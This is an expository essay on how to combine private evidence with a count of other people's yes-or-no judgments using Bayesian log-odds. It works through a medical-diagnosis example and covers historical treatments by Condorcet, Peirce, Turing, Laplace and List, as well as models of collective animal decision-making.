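# Combining Private Evidence with a Count of Other People's Judgments: The Log-Odds Rule and the Assumptions It Needs

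## The problem and the probability it requires

People who face a yes-or-no question often have both their own evidence and a count of how other people answered it. How much the count should change their belief is a problem in formal epistemology, the part of philosophy that uses mathematics to study reasonable belief. Under fairly strict conditions, the problem has an exact solution, in which the person represents each source of information as one number and adds the numbers.

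A doctor suspects that a patient has a condition, runs a test, and gets a positive result. The doctor then learns that ten colleagues have examined the same patient, and that three diagnosed the condition and seven did not. How probable is it now that the patient has the condition?

Let H be the answer "the patient has the condition" and not-H the answer "the patient does not". The positive test is the doctor's private evidence, E. The colleagues' verdicts are the social information, which in general takes the form "k of n peers judged H true and the other n − k judged it false". The doctor also needs a prior, r, which people tend to forget. It is the probability of H before counting either the test or the colleagues' verdicts. If one in five patients with these complaints has the condition, 0.2 is a reasonable prior.

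The count "three of ten" leaves out the colleagues' reasons, their confidence and the order in which they spoke. The seven who said no may have noticed a sign that rules the condition out, or they may all have misread the same blurred scan. A colleague who was nearly certain counts the same as one who guessed. If a senior colleague spoke first and the other six just went along, the seven noes may be little more evidence than one. To get a probability from the count, the doctor has to replace this missing detail with something. The simplest substitute is a single figure for how often a colleague gets such cases right, the accuracy p, together with an assumption about how the colleagues' mistakes relate to one another.

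### Odds, log-odds and the likelihood ratio

Probability here means degree of belief. The patient already has the condition or doesn't, so a probability of 0.2 describes the doctor's information, not a chance process inside the patient. Condorcet's 1785 encyclopedia article *Probabilité* illustrates this with an urn that holds a billion white tickets and one black one. An onlooker who has seen nothing should give "white" the same probability whether nobody has drawn a ticket yet, somebody has drawn a white one and hidden it, or somebody has drawn the black one and hidden it. This holds even though "white" is certainly false in the last case.

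The odds of H are the probability of H divided by the probability of not-H. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability of H | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.847 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.386 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.197 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.595 |

Probabilities the same distance above and below one half have log-odds of equal size and opposite sign, so 0.8 has log-odds of 1.386 and 0.2 has −1.386. The same change in probability changes the log-odds more near 0 or 1 than near one half. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.405 to the log-odds, while going from 0.9 to 0.99, a smaller step in probability, adds about 2.4.

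Suppose the test comes back positive for 90% of patients who have the condition and for 10% of patients who do not. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. Both figures matter, because a test that came back positive for 90% of patients in both groups would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and its result would not change the probability that a patient has the condition.

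Bayes' theorem connects the pieces. With a vertical bar for "given", it makes the probability of H after the evidence P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E). The same formula holds with not-H in place of H, and dividing the one by the other cancels P(E):

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]

New odds equal old odds times the likelihood ratio. The doctor's prior of 0.2 is odds of 1/4, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 9 gives odds of 2.25, or a probability of 0.69. Counting patients gives the same result. Of 100 such patients, 20 have the condition and 18 of them test positive, while 80 do not have it and 8 of them test positive. The odds that a patient who tests positive has the condition are therefore 18 to 8, or 2.25. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, −1.386 + 2.197 = 0.811, which is the logarithm of 2.25.

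The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is called the weight of evidence. *Weight of Evidence*, by the statistician I. J. Good, states its basic property as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". Good also argued that evidence should be measured only this way. The strength of a piece of evidence should depend only on how probable the evidence is if H is true and how probable it is if H is false. The final probability should depend only on that strength and the prior. Together, these two requirements force the measure to be a function of the likelihood ratio. If weights must also add up, taking the logarithm of the ratio meets that requirement.

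A piece of evidence cannot raise the probability by the same number of points whatever the starting probability. Good uses an increase of 0.25 as an example. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 is ordinary, but going from 0.75 to 1 means becoming certain, and going from 0.9 to 1.15 is impossible.

### Reports that are independent once the truth is fixed

Adding weights is safe only under a condition that is easy to misread. Suppose someone in a windowless office texts two friends, in two other buildings, to ask whether it is raining. It rains on half of all days. Each friend gives the wrong answer one time in ten, for separate reasons. One sometimes misreads messages, and the other sometimes hits the wrong key.

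The two friends' answers are not independent overall. Before either replies, the probability that the second friend will say "rain" is 0.5. Once the first friend has said "rain", it rises to 0.82, because rain is now 90% probable and the second friend is right with probability 0.9 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). But if the person already knows that it is raining, the second friend will say "rain" with probability 0.9, whatever the first friend said. The answers are correlated only because both depend on the weather. Such answers are conditionally independent, which means that once it is known whether H is true, learning one item of evidence does not change the probability of another. This must hold both if H is true and if H is false.

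When it does hold, likelihood ratios multiply. Turing worked an example with invented figures in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a codebreaking paper written during the Second World War and published decades later. In his example, one man in five dies of heart failure. A man died in his bed, his bedroom was on the ground floor, and his father died of heart failure. The problem is to find the odds that he also died of heart failure.

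| Fact | If heart failure | If another cause | Likelihood ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.67 | 0.981 |
| Father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.4 | 0.875 |
| Bedroom on ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 2.303 |

The product of the three ratios is 64, and multiplying it by the prior odds of 1/4 gives 16. Adding the logarithms gives −1.386 + 0.981 + 0.875 + 2.303 = 2.773, which is the logarithm of 16.

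Turing explicitly assumed that if we already knew the man died of heart failure, learning where he slept would not make it more likely that he died in bed. We can doubt this even in such a simple example, because a man too ill to climb the stairs might move his bed downstairs and then spend more time in it. If so, the first and third facts provide some of the same evidence, and 16 is too high.

*The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (Good, 2003) gives a form of the sum that holds even with such overlap, in which the weight of two items together is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second *given the first*. Conditional independence lets the agent drop "given the first" and weigh each item as if it had come alone. This spares the doctor a lot of work, who would otherwise have to assess the tenth colleague's verdict in light of the test and the other nine verdicts.

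### From Condorcet to Good

Etz and Wagenmakers trace the use of the likelihood ratio as a measure of evidence, before it had that name, to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, applied it to votes in a book on the probability that majority decisions are correct. In the passage Barnett translates in *The French Connection*, Condorcet starts by assuming that the voters are equally right-minded and have "equal insight", that none of them influences the others, and that all of them vote in good faith. Barnett points out that equal insight let Condorcet give every voter the same probability of being right. Condorcet knew that real assemblies don't meet these assumptions, and he considers unequal voters, influence and bad faith later in the book.

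The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce arrived at the additive form in 1878. He imagined two methods of inference, one right 81% of the time and the other 93%, with unrelated errors. When both give the same answer, the odds that it is correct are 81/19 × 93/7, or about 57 to 1. Because the odds multiply, Peirce reasoned, the strength of belief should be proportional to their logarithm. One can then add up the arguments for a conclusion, subtract the arguments against it and believe according to the remainder, which he called balancing reasons. Peirce's sum has no term for the prior, so it gives the probability of a particular answer only when the odds start out even. I. J. Good thought Peirce had come very close to the right definition of weight of evidence.

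Peirce objected to the rule, with good reason. Suppose a bean from a large bag is hidden under a thimble. If twenty draws from the bag, with each bean put back afterwards, all come up black, it seems very likely that the hidden bean is black too. If 2,000 draws instead give 1,010 black and 990 white, the surplus of black is again twenty, so the rule gives the same strong belief, but the chance that the hidden bean is black is only about even. The rule fails here because it treats each draw as a separate argument of fixed strength. The draws are evidence about the hidden bean only through the unknown mixture in the bag. Each draw is therefore also evidence about the other draws, and they are not independent even given the colour of the hidden bean. A count of votes avoids Peirce's objection only if each vote has a known strength of its own.

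Turing arrived at the same quantity while working on German naval ciphers. His wartime paper, *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography Part 1*, is held by the National Archives and dated to 1941 or 1942. Codebreaking required multiplying thousands of factors, so Turing worked in logarithms. He named the unit the ban, after the town of Banbury, where printers produced the sheets for recording the scores. A ban is a tenfold change in the odds, and a deciban is a tenth of a ban. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, recalls that Turing did not know of Peirce's paper. When Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, told him that the whole idea was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem, Turing answered, "I suppose so". Good estimated that a deciban is about the smallest change in evidence that a person can feel. It raises a probability of 0.50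 to about 0.56.

### A correct majority, and a correct answer given the vote

Condorcet is now known mainly for the jury theorem, which resembles what the doctor needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) assumes that each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability of a correct majority then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. With an accuracy of 0.6, a single voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of eleven about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Modern versions usually assume independence given the state of the world, as in the rain example.

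75% is the probability that most of the eleven will vote "guilty" if the defendant is guilty. A court needs the probability that the defendant is guilty, given how the jurors voted. List (2004) distinguishes the two in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*. The first is useful to someone designing a jury system, who wants to know how often it will find the truth. It is of limited use to a court or a doctor, because it takes as given what they are trying to find out.

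List shows that a jury's probability of reaching the correct verdict equals the probability of guilt after a guilty verdict when the number of jurors is odd, the prior probability of guilt is one half, and the court knows only that a majority voted guilty, not how large it was. With a different prior, the two probabilities differ. If only one defendant in twenty is guilty, a majority guilty verdict from eleven jurors, each with an accuracy of 0.6, leaves the probability of guilt at about 14%, although the same jury still reaches the correct verdict 75% of the time.

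They also differ when the court knows the size of the majority. If the prior is again even and the jurors split six to five for guilt, five votes on each side cancel and the probability of guilt is 0.6, the same as if only one juror had voted. If all eleven say guilty, it is about 0.99. The 75% figure is an average over splits like these, so a court that knows the split has no reason to use it.

Condorcet recognised the court's problem. In *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements, principalement en matière criminelle* (1835), the mathematician Poisson credited him with treating guilt and innocence in turn as the unknown cause of an observed verdict, and then using Bayes' principle to work back to the cause. But Condorcet's formula left out the prior, and List shows that it is the special case in which the prior is one half. Poisson objected to the same omission in Pierre-Simon Laplace's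 formula for the chance of a mistaken verdict, which supposed that there was no presumption of guilt before the jury voted. Poisson considered this plainly false, because nobody reached a French criminal court without an arrest and a formal accusation, and he thought these already made guilt more likely than not.

The doctor, like the court, knows the result of a particular vote, and so needs the probability of H given a positive test and three yes votes out of ten. If conditional independence holds throughout, the log-odds of H given this evidence are the prior log-odds, plus the weight of the test, plus a fixed amount for each yes vote and minus the same amount for each no vote.

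## Deriving the rule and working it with numbers

The doctor wants P(H|E, V), the probability that the patient has the condition given the positive test E and the vote V, where V is the report that k of n colleagues said yes. Bayes' theorem in its odds form can take the test and the vote as one combined piece of evidence:

P(H|E, V) / P(not-H|E, V) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E, V|H) / P(E, V|not-H)]

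This line assumes only that there are two rival answers, that exactly one of them is true, and that the prior is strictly between 0 and 1. A doctor whose prior is exactly 0 or 1 will keep that probability whatever the test result and the colleagues' judgments are.

The probability of two things together is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, so

P(E, V|H) = P(E|H) × P(V|H, E)

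and the same holds with not-H in place of H. This is still only arithmetic, but the last factor is awkward. To fill it in, the doctor would have to know how colleagues vote on patients who have the condition and also test positive.

The first substantive assumption removes that difficulty. It is that the votes are independent of the test given the truth about the patient, so P(V|H, E) = P(V|H) and P(V|not-H, E) = P(V|not-H). It fails if the colleagues read the same test report, because a false positive would then mislead them along with the doctor. *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (2022) models individuals who choose in turn between two options, and derives the same step from the more basic assumption that their private signals are independent given which option is correct. Earlier choices depend only on earlier individuals'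 signals, so given which option is correct, they are also independent of the next individual's signal. But individuals in that model see every earlier choice and may copy it. Votes can therefore be independent of the doctor's test but far from independent of one another, so the doctor has to check both.

The odds are now a product of three ratios:

[r / (1 − r)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)] × [P(V|H) / P(V|not-H)]

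To work out the third, suppose the doctor has a list of names: colleagues 1, 2 and 3 said yes, and the other seven said no. If the votes are independent given the truth, the probability of the whole list is the product of ten probabilities, one for each vote. If every colleague also has the same known accuracy p, and it is the same for patients with and without the condition, each of those probabilities is either p or 1 − p. When the patient has the condition, each yes has probability p and each no has probability 1 − p, so the list has probability p^3 × (1 − p)^7. When the patient does not have it, the yes votes are the mistakes, so the list has probability (1 − p)^3 × p^7.

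The doctor has only the count, which fits many lists. There are 120 ways to choose which three of ten people say yes, and each of the 120 lists has the same probability, so the probability of the count is 120 times the probability of one list. For k of n the multiplier is the binomial coefficient, n! / (k! (n − k)!). It counts lists, and the number of lists does not depend on whether the patient is ill. The same 120 therefore appears above and below the line and cancels:

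P(V|H) / P(V|not-H) = [120 × p^3 × (1 − p)^7] / [120 × (1 − p)^3 × p^7] = (p / (1 − p))^(3 − 7)

The exponent is the margin m, the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes. Because the coefficient cancels, learning which three people said yes would not change the doctor's probability. This relies on the assumption that everyone is equally accurate, since it would matter who said yes if one of them were a better diagnostician than the rest.

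Taking logarithms gives the log-odds rule:

posterior log-odds = ln[r / (1 − r)] + ln[P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)] + m × ln[p / (1 − p)]

Recent papers in different fields use the same sum. *Exact log-odds representation and mean-field criticality of a growing social group model* (2026) describes a group that admits a candidate after m evaluators all approve. The log-odds that the new member is fit are the prior log-odds plus m equal terms, one for each verdict. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) studies AI credibility indicators for online information and calls the margin times the vote weight the "naive public log-odds". The word "naive" fits because people in its model can see earlier judgments before making their own.

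The doctor can use the rule if all of the following hold.

1. Exactly one of the two answers is true.
2. The prior describes what the doctor knew before both the test and the votes. If the figure of 0.2 already reflects a chat with two of the colleagues, their votes count twice.
3. The doctor knows how often the test comes back positive for patients with the condition and for patients without it.
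4. Given the truth, the votes are independent of the test. This fails if the colleagues saw the result.
5. Given the truth, the votes are independent of one another. This fails if seven colleagues misread the same blurred scan, or if six of them followed the seventh.
6. All the colleagues have the same accuracy, and the doctor knows it before seeing how they voted.
7. That accuracy is the same whether or not the patient has the condition. A colleague who says yes whenever in doubt will be right more often about the ill than about the healthy.
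8. The count covers everyone who gave a verdict, or at least nobody chose which verdicts to pass on by looking at what they were.

### Three yes votes and seven no votes

With the prior of 0.2, the positive test left the doctor at log-odds of 0.811. If colleagues are right 60% of the time, each vote is worth ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, so a margin of −4 subtracts 1.622. The total is −0.811, a probability of 0.31. At this accuracy, the starting log-odds happen to equal exactly two votes, so four net votes against move the doctor from two votes above even odds to two votes below.

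With an even prior it is easier to compare the test directly with the colleagues. Suppose that half of such patients have the condition, and that the test comes back positive for 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio is 4, the test alone makes the condition 80% probable, and the colleagues again split three to seven. With an accuracy of 0.6 the sum is

0 + 1.386 − 1.622 = −0.236

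which is a probability of 0.44. The vote has turned a fairly confident yes into a slight no.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 10,000 patients, 5,000 have the condition, and 4,000 of them test positive. Ten colleagues, each with an accuracy of 0.6, give exactly three yes votes to about 4.2% of these 4,000, or 170 patients. Of the 5,000 without the condition, 1,000 test positive, and about 21.5% of these, or 215 patients, get exactly three yes votes. So 170 of the 385 patients in the doctor's situation, or 44%, have the condition.

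The answer depends heavily on the accuracy:

| Accuracy of each colleague | Weight of one vote | Contribution of the 3–7 vote | Final log-odds | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.386 | 0.80 |
| 0.55 | 0.201 | −0.803 | 0.584 | 0.64 |
| 0.586 | 0.347 | −1.386 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.405 | −1.622 | −0.236 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.847 | −3.389 | −2.003 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 1.386 | −5.545 | −4.159 | 0.015 |

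The rule gives no weight to the votes of colleagues who are right half the time, because those votes are no more informative than coin flips. If colleagues are right less than half the time, their votes get negative weight, so a no from one of them is evidence for yes.

The test and the vote cancel when 4 × ((1 − p)/p)^4 = 1. Then p/(1 − p) is the fourth root of 4, or 1.414, and p is 1.414/2.414, or about 0.586. A doctor should still think the condition more likely than not if she believes her colleagues' accuracy is below 0.586, and less likely than not if she believes it is above. More generally, if the prior and the private evidence together give odds of R in favour of H, and the net margin against H is d votes, the break-even accuracy is R^(1/d) / (1 + R^(1/d)).

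People can easily misjudge others' accuracy by enough to change which answer the rule favours. Dasaratha and He (2026), in *Attention and Social Learning*, paid 600 people to judge whether a grid of 225 balls held more orange or more purple ones. Those who earned 5 cents for a correct answer were right 63% of the time, and those who earned $1.25 were right 69% of the time. A second group guessed that these figures were 57% and 60%. Suppose an agent's own evidence favours one answer by 4 to 1, but only three of ten low-paid judges choose it and the other seven choose the alternative. Suppose also that each judge has the average accuracy. An agent who believes the 57% figure gives the original answer a probability of 0.56 and keeps it. With the real figure of 63%, the probability is 0.32, and the agent should switch.

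### How many colleagues outweigh a test

Dividing the weight of the private evidence by the weight of one vote converts the evidence into votes. At an accuracy of 0.6, a test with a likelihood ratio of 4 is worth 1.386/0.405, or 3.4 votes. If three colleagues all say no, the doctor should still think the condition more likely than not, but if four all say no, the doctor should think it less likely than not. The table gives the smallest number of unanimous colleagues whose votes outweigh a piece of private evidence, starting from an even prior.

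| Likelihood ratio of private evidence | Accuracy 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 23 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Two of the entries involve exact ties. A positive result from a test that is right for 80% of patients in both groups counts the same in the sum as a yes from a colleague with an accuracy of 0.8. One such colleague who says no cancels the result exactly, so it takes two to outweigh it. The same is true for a likelihood ratio of 9 and an accuracy of 0.9.

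If the colleagues disagree, the figures in the table are net margins. When one colleague changes sides, the margin moves by two, because one side gains a vote and the other loses one. With an accuracy of 0.6, a vote of four to six instead of three to seven would have raised the probability of the condition from 0.44 to 0.64.

### When the two mistakes are not equally bad

Whether the doctor should treat depends on both the probability of illness, 0.44, and the harm from each possible error. Let F be the harm from treating a healthy patient and G the harm from leaving an ill one untreated. The expected harm is F times the probability of not-H if the doctor treats, and G times the probability of H if the doctor does not. Treatment is therefore better when the odds of H exceed F/G. In the example the odds are 0.79, so the doctor should treat if a missed case is more than about 1.27 times as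 bad as a needless treatment.

When one error is worse than the other, the threshold for action on the log-odds scale moves from 0 to ln(F/G), but the sum doesn't change. If missing a case is ten times as bad as treating unnecessarily, the threshold drops to −2.303, a probability of 0.09. The doctor should then treat even if colleagues are right 70% of the time, because the probability of the condition, 0.12, is still above the threshold.

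Courts usually have the opposite asymmetry, because convicting an innocent person seems worse than acquitting a guilty one. Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), held that a criminal court really decides whether citizens have more to fear from its mistakes or from the crimes that would follow if it freed the guilty. Poisson, in *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases* (1837), added that the threshold varies by juror and charge, and that an army facing the enemy sets it much lower.

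For any threshold probability c, the rule can be solved for the margin that reaches it. List does this for votes alone, with no separate private evidence. In log-odds form the result is

smallest sufficient margin = (ln[c / (1 − c)] − ln[r / (1 − r)]) / ln[p / (1 − p)]

In one of List's examples, the prior probability of guilt is 0.001, roughly that of someone picked at random, each juror has an accuracy of 0.6, and conviction requires a probability of 0.99. Guilty votes must then outnumber not-guilty votes by at least 29. A jury of twelve is too small to convict, and even if all twelve voted guilty, the probability of guilt would be only about 11%. A jury of 29 would have to be unanimous, while a jury of 600 could convict with 315 votes, or 52.5%.

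Voting rules usually require a fixed share of the votes, such as two thirds or ten out of twelve. List argues that this is hard to justify if the aim is to find the truth and the jury model holds, because the same share corresponds to different probabilities of guilt in juries of different sizes. For example, if jurors have an accuracy of 0.6 and conviction takes two thirds of the votes, about 600 of 1,000 jurors will vote to convict a guilty defendant. Conviction needs 667, so the defendant will almost certainly go free. With a fixed margin instead, the probability of a correct verdict approaches 1 as the jury grows, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. A fixed share may still be justified for other reasons, such as protecting minorities.

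### Why 507 to 493 beats 12 to 0

List states the dependence on the margin as two theorems. The first gives the probability that the majority's answer is true. For a prior r and a margin m it is

r × p^m / [r × p^m + (1 − r) × (1 − p)^m]

The second formula leaves out the prior and gives the likelihood ratio of the vote, (p/(1 − p))^m. Neither formula contains the number of voters or the share who voted yes, so with the prior and the accuracy fixed, only the margin matters. List shows that the same is true of two other measures of how much evidence supports a hypothesis: the rise in its probability and the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

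List's example compares a jury of 12 that votes 12 to 0 for guilt with a jury of 1,000 that votes 507 to 493. The margins are 12 and 14, so the second vote is stronger evidence of guilt. If each juror has an accuracy of 0.6, the likelihood ratios are about 130 and 292. From an even prior, the probabilities of guilt are then 0.992 and 0.997.

This follows because opposite votes cancel. Suppose one juror says guilty and another, equally accurate, says innocent. Whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, one juror is right and the other wrong, so the probability of these two votes is p × (1 − p) in either case. The pair therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and, as Poisson pointed out, does not change the earlier probability of guilt. In the large jury, 493 such pairs cancel, leaving fourteen votes for guilt and none against.

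Most people will still find this hard to accept, as Laplace did. He considered nearly the same comparison, between a conviction by 112 votes to 100 and one by 12 to 0. Both margins are 12, so the two convictions are equally reliable under the log-odds rule. Laplace thought that anyone who believed this "would be greatly mistaken", since a hundred votes for acquittal suggest that the proof is weak and unanimity suggests that it is strong. He calculated the probability of a mistaken conviction as about one in five in the first case and 1 in 8,192 in the second. He found the same pattern in small courts. Five votes out of eight and four out of six both give a margin of two, but he put the probability of error above a quarter for the first and below a quarter for the second.

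List's theorems treat the accuracy as a fixed number that the court knows in advance, whereas Laplace inferred it from the vote, assuming it could be anything from one half to 1. A split of 501 to 500 then suggests that the judges are barely more accurate than a coin toss, since highly accurate judges would very rarely divide so evenly. Poisson saw that the size of the jury drops out of the calculation if the jurors' accuracy is known beforehand, but not if the court has to infer it from the majority.

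The vote in List's example fits the assumed accuracy poorly. If 1,000 jurors each have an accuracy of 0.6 and the defendant is guilty, about 600 should vote guilty, with a standard deviation of about 15. A count of 507 is six standard deviations too low. If the defendant is innocent, about 400 should vote guilty, and 507 is almost seven standard deviations too high. The vote is very improbable either way, but it is 292 times as probable if the defendant is guilty, and a court certain of the 0.6 would have to use that ratio. A sensible court would conclude that the figure of 0.6 was wrong, or that the jurors had not voted independently. The intuition against the margin rule is therefore a good reason to question the rule's assumptions, but it does not refute the theorem.

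Unequal accuracy for the two answers also breaks the rule, because a yes and a no then no longer cancel.

### The same rule as 1/(1 + aS)

Biologists who study animal groups write the rule differently. Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja (2011), in *Collective Animal Behavior from Bayesian Estimation and Probability Matching*, modelled an animal that must choose between two places, x and y, after seeing where others have gone. Write Y for "y is the better place", X for "x is the better place", C for what the animal knows by itself and B for the others' behaviour. Dividing the top and bottom of Bayes' theorem by the top gives

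P(Y|C, B) = 1 / (1 + aS)

where a = P(X|C) / P(Y|C) and S = P(B|X, C) / P(B|Y, C). The non-social term, a, gives the odds against y on the animal's own information. The social term, S, is the likelihood ratio of the others' behaviour, again with x on top. Their product is the final odds against y, and anything with odds of aS against it has a probability of 1/(1 + aS).

In the doctor's case, with an even prior and a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds against the condition after the test are 1/4, so a is 0.25. Four net no votes at an accuracy of 0.6 make S equal to 1.5^4, or 5.06. The product of a and S is 1.27, so the probability of the condition is 1/(1 + 1.27), or 0.44, as before. Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja describe a as a likelihood ratio, but it is a ratio of the animal's probabilities after it has used its own information, so it already includes the prior.

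Because C appears in both parts of S, the formula is exact without assuming independence. *Adversity magnifies the importance of social information in decision-making* uses the same formula for a person choosing between two doors, and notes that the social term also depends on the non-social information. To get the simple rule, Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja have to assume that the animal treats the others' behaviours as independent of one another, which they call a strong hypothesis. S then becomes a product with one factor for each animal, and a term that counts the possible sequences of decisions cancels, as the binomial coefficient did. If a move to x is as reliable a sign as a move to y, S reduces to s^(−Δn), where Δn is the number of animals at y minus the number at x. The reliability s is the odds that an animal chooses correctly, p/(1 − p). The value that best fitted their stickleback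 data, 2.5, corresponds to an accuracy of 0.71.

Their version also covers abstentions. Each undecided animal contributes its own factor to S, and that factor equals 1 if indecision is equally likely whichever place is better. Similarly, the doctor can ignore a colleague who says "I can't tell", as long as colleagues say this equally often about patients with and without the condition.

To turn a probability into a choice, Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja assume probability matching, in which an animal that gives y a probability of 0.44 goes to y 44% of the time. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, matching is worse than always taking the likelier option, because it is right about 51% of the time in this example rather than 56%. Matching can still be the better strategy when animals compete for resources, or when the probabilities change as they learn. Mann (2018), in *Collective decision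 making by rational individuals*, objects that rational agents would not choose at random, and that their choices look random to an experimenter because the experimenter cannot see their private information.

The margin rule also requires that only one of the two options can be right. Arganda, Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja (2012), in *A common rule for decision-making in animal collectives across species*, dropped this requirement. A customer entering one restaurant gives a passer-by some reason to think it is good, but much less reason to think the restaurant next door is bad. In the paper's formula, each animal at one place counts as only a fraction of a vote against the other. If the fraction is 1, the formula gives the margin rule, and if it is 0, animals at one place don't count against the other at all. The doctor's question meets the requirement because "the patient has the condition"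 and "the patient does not" cannot both be true. The question of which of two treatments works may not meet it, since both might work, and a colleague's vote for one is then not a full vote against the other.

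## Counting the prior and one's own evidence once each

The log-odds rule has separate terms for the prior and the private evidence, but people rarely keep the two apart. A doctor who has examined a patient usually ends up with one opinion, such as "80% likely", which already includes the prior. If the doctor enters that figure as the private evidence and then adds the prior log-odds, the prior is counted twice.

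Suppose the prior was 0.2. The opinion of 0.8 has log-odds of 1.386 and the prior has log-odds of −1.386, so adding them gives zero and moves the doctor from 80% to 50% before hearing from any colleagues. If ten colleagues, each with an accuracy of 0.6, then split three for and seven against, the mistaken total is −1.622, a probability of 0.16. The correct total is 1.386 − 1.622 = −0.236, a probability of 0.44.

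The log-odds of the opinion are the prior log-odds plus the weight of the private evidence, so subtraction recovers the weight:

weight of private evidence = log-odds of current opinion − log-odds of prior

The same 80% opinion can rest on very different evidence:

| Prior | Weight of the evidence behind an opinion of 0.8 | Likelihood ratio | Probability if the prior counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|
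| 0.2 | 2.773 | 16 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.386 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.539 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | −0.811 | 0.44 | 0.97 |

In the last row the doctor's evidence was against H, and the opinion is high only because the prior was higher. In the second row the mistake does no harm, because an even prior has log-odds of zero. Anyone who learns the rule from examples with even priors could make this mistake for a long time without noticing.

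A doctor who only wants an updated probability can add the margin times the vote weight to the log-odds of the current opinion, without subtracting the prior log-odds first. The doctor does need to subtract them if the prior turns out to be wrong. If the doctor learns that one in twenty such patients has the condition, rather than one in five, the weight of the evidence stays at 2.773, the prior log-odds become −2.944, and the probability before any votes falls from 0.80 to 0.46.

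Subtraction also works on other people's opinions. *Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) points out that people often describe how their view has shifted when they can't list all the experience that shifted it. A colleague whose probability has risen from 0.3 to 0.6 has multiplied the odds by 3.5. The doctor can use that figure without knowing what the colleague's evidence was, as long as they both agree on how probable that evidence would be under each hypothesis and it is independent of the doctor's own evidence.

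### One's own verdict as an eleventh vote

A doctor might instead treat herself as one more voter. If her evidence favours the condition and her ten colleagues split three to seven, the count becomes four to seven. With an even prior and an accuracy of 0.6 for everyone, the margin of −3 gives the condition a probability of 0.23. The next table compares this with entering the evidence itself.

| Likelihood ratio of her evidence | Probability using the evidence | Probability using her verdict as a vote |
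|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.23 |

Her vote records which way her evidence points but not how strongly. Counting the vote therefore gives a faint hint too much weight and discards nearly all the weight of a decisive test. The two methods give the same result only when her evidence is exactly as strong as an average vote.

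With an uneven prior, the vote can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the prior is 0.2 and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. Her opinion is then 0.43, so her verdict is no. Entering that verdict subtracts 0.405 from the log-odds, although her evidence should add 1.099. (Priors can tilt her colleagues' votes in the same way.)

She also should not enter both her evidence and a verdict that simply follows from it, because the verdict adds nothing once the evidence is in the sum. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar point about rules that let an agent weight different people's opinions. The agent's own opinion must have a weight of exactly one, or she would change her mind just by consulting herself.

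All this assumes she has read her evidence correctly. Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, lists familiar reasons for doubting one's own thinking, among them lack of sleep, alcohol and emotional ties. Suppose a doctor, when alert, sees a "strong yes" in the scans of half the patients who have the condition and one in 200 of those who don't, a likelihood ratio of 100. After a night shift she misreads one scan in ten, and half of those misreadings are a strong yes whether or not the patient is ill. She now sees a strong yes in 50% of patients with the condition and 5.45% of those without it, so the likelihood ratio drops from 100 to about 9. With the three-to-seven vote, her probability should be 0.64 rather than 0.95.

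Few people know their own error rates in that much detail. If she knows only that her yes-or-no verdicts after a night shift are right 60% of the time, counting her verdict as one vote with accuracy 0.6 is better than entering a likelihood ratio of 100 that she has no reason to trust.

### Three people who each report 50%

When peers report probabilities instead of votes, their priors can enter the sum several times. Suppose three people share a prior of 0.2, and each has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, independent of the others' given the truth. Each person multiplies the prior odds of 1/4 by 4 and reports a probability of 0.5.

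Adding their log-odds gives 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, or 0.5 again, as if three people with evidence for H had found nothing. The prior has gone in three times and cancelled all three pieces of evidence. To correct this, subtract the prior log-odds from each report, which leaves a weight of 1.386 per person, and then add the prior back once:

−1.386 + 3 × 1.386 = 2.773

This equals odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94. For n people with a common prior, the combined log-odds are the sum of the n reported log-odds minus n − 1 times the prior log-odds.

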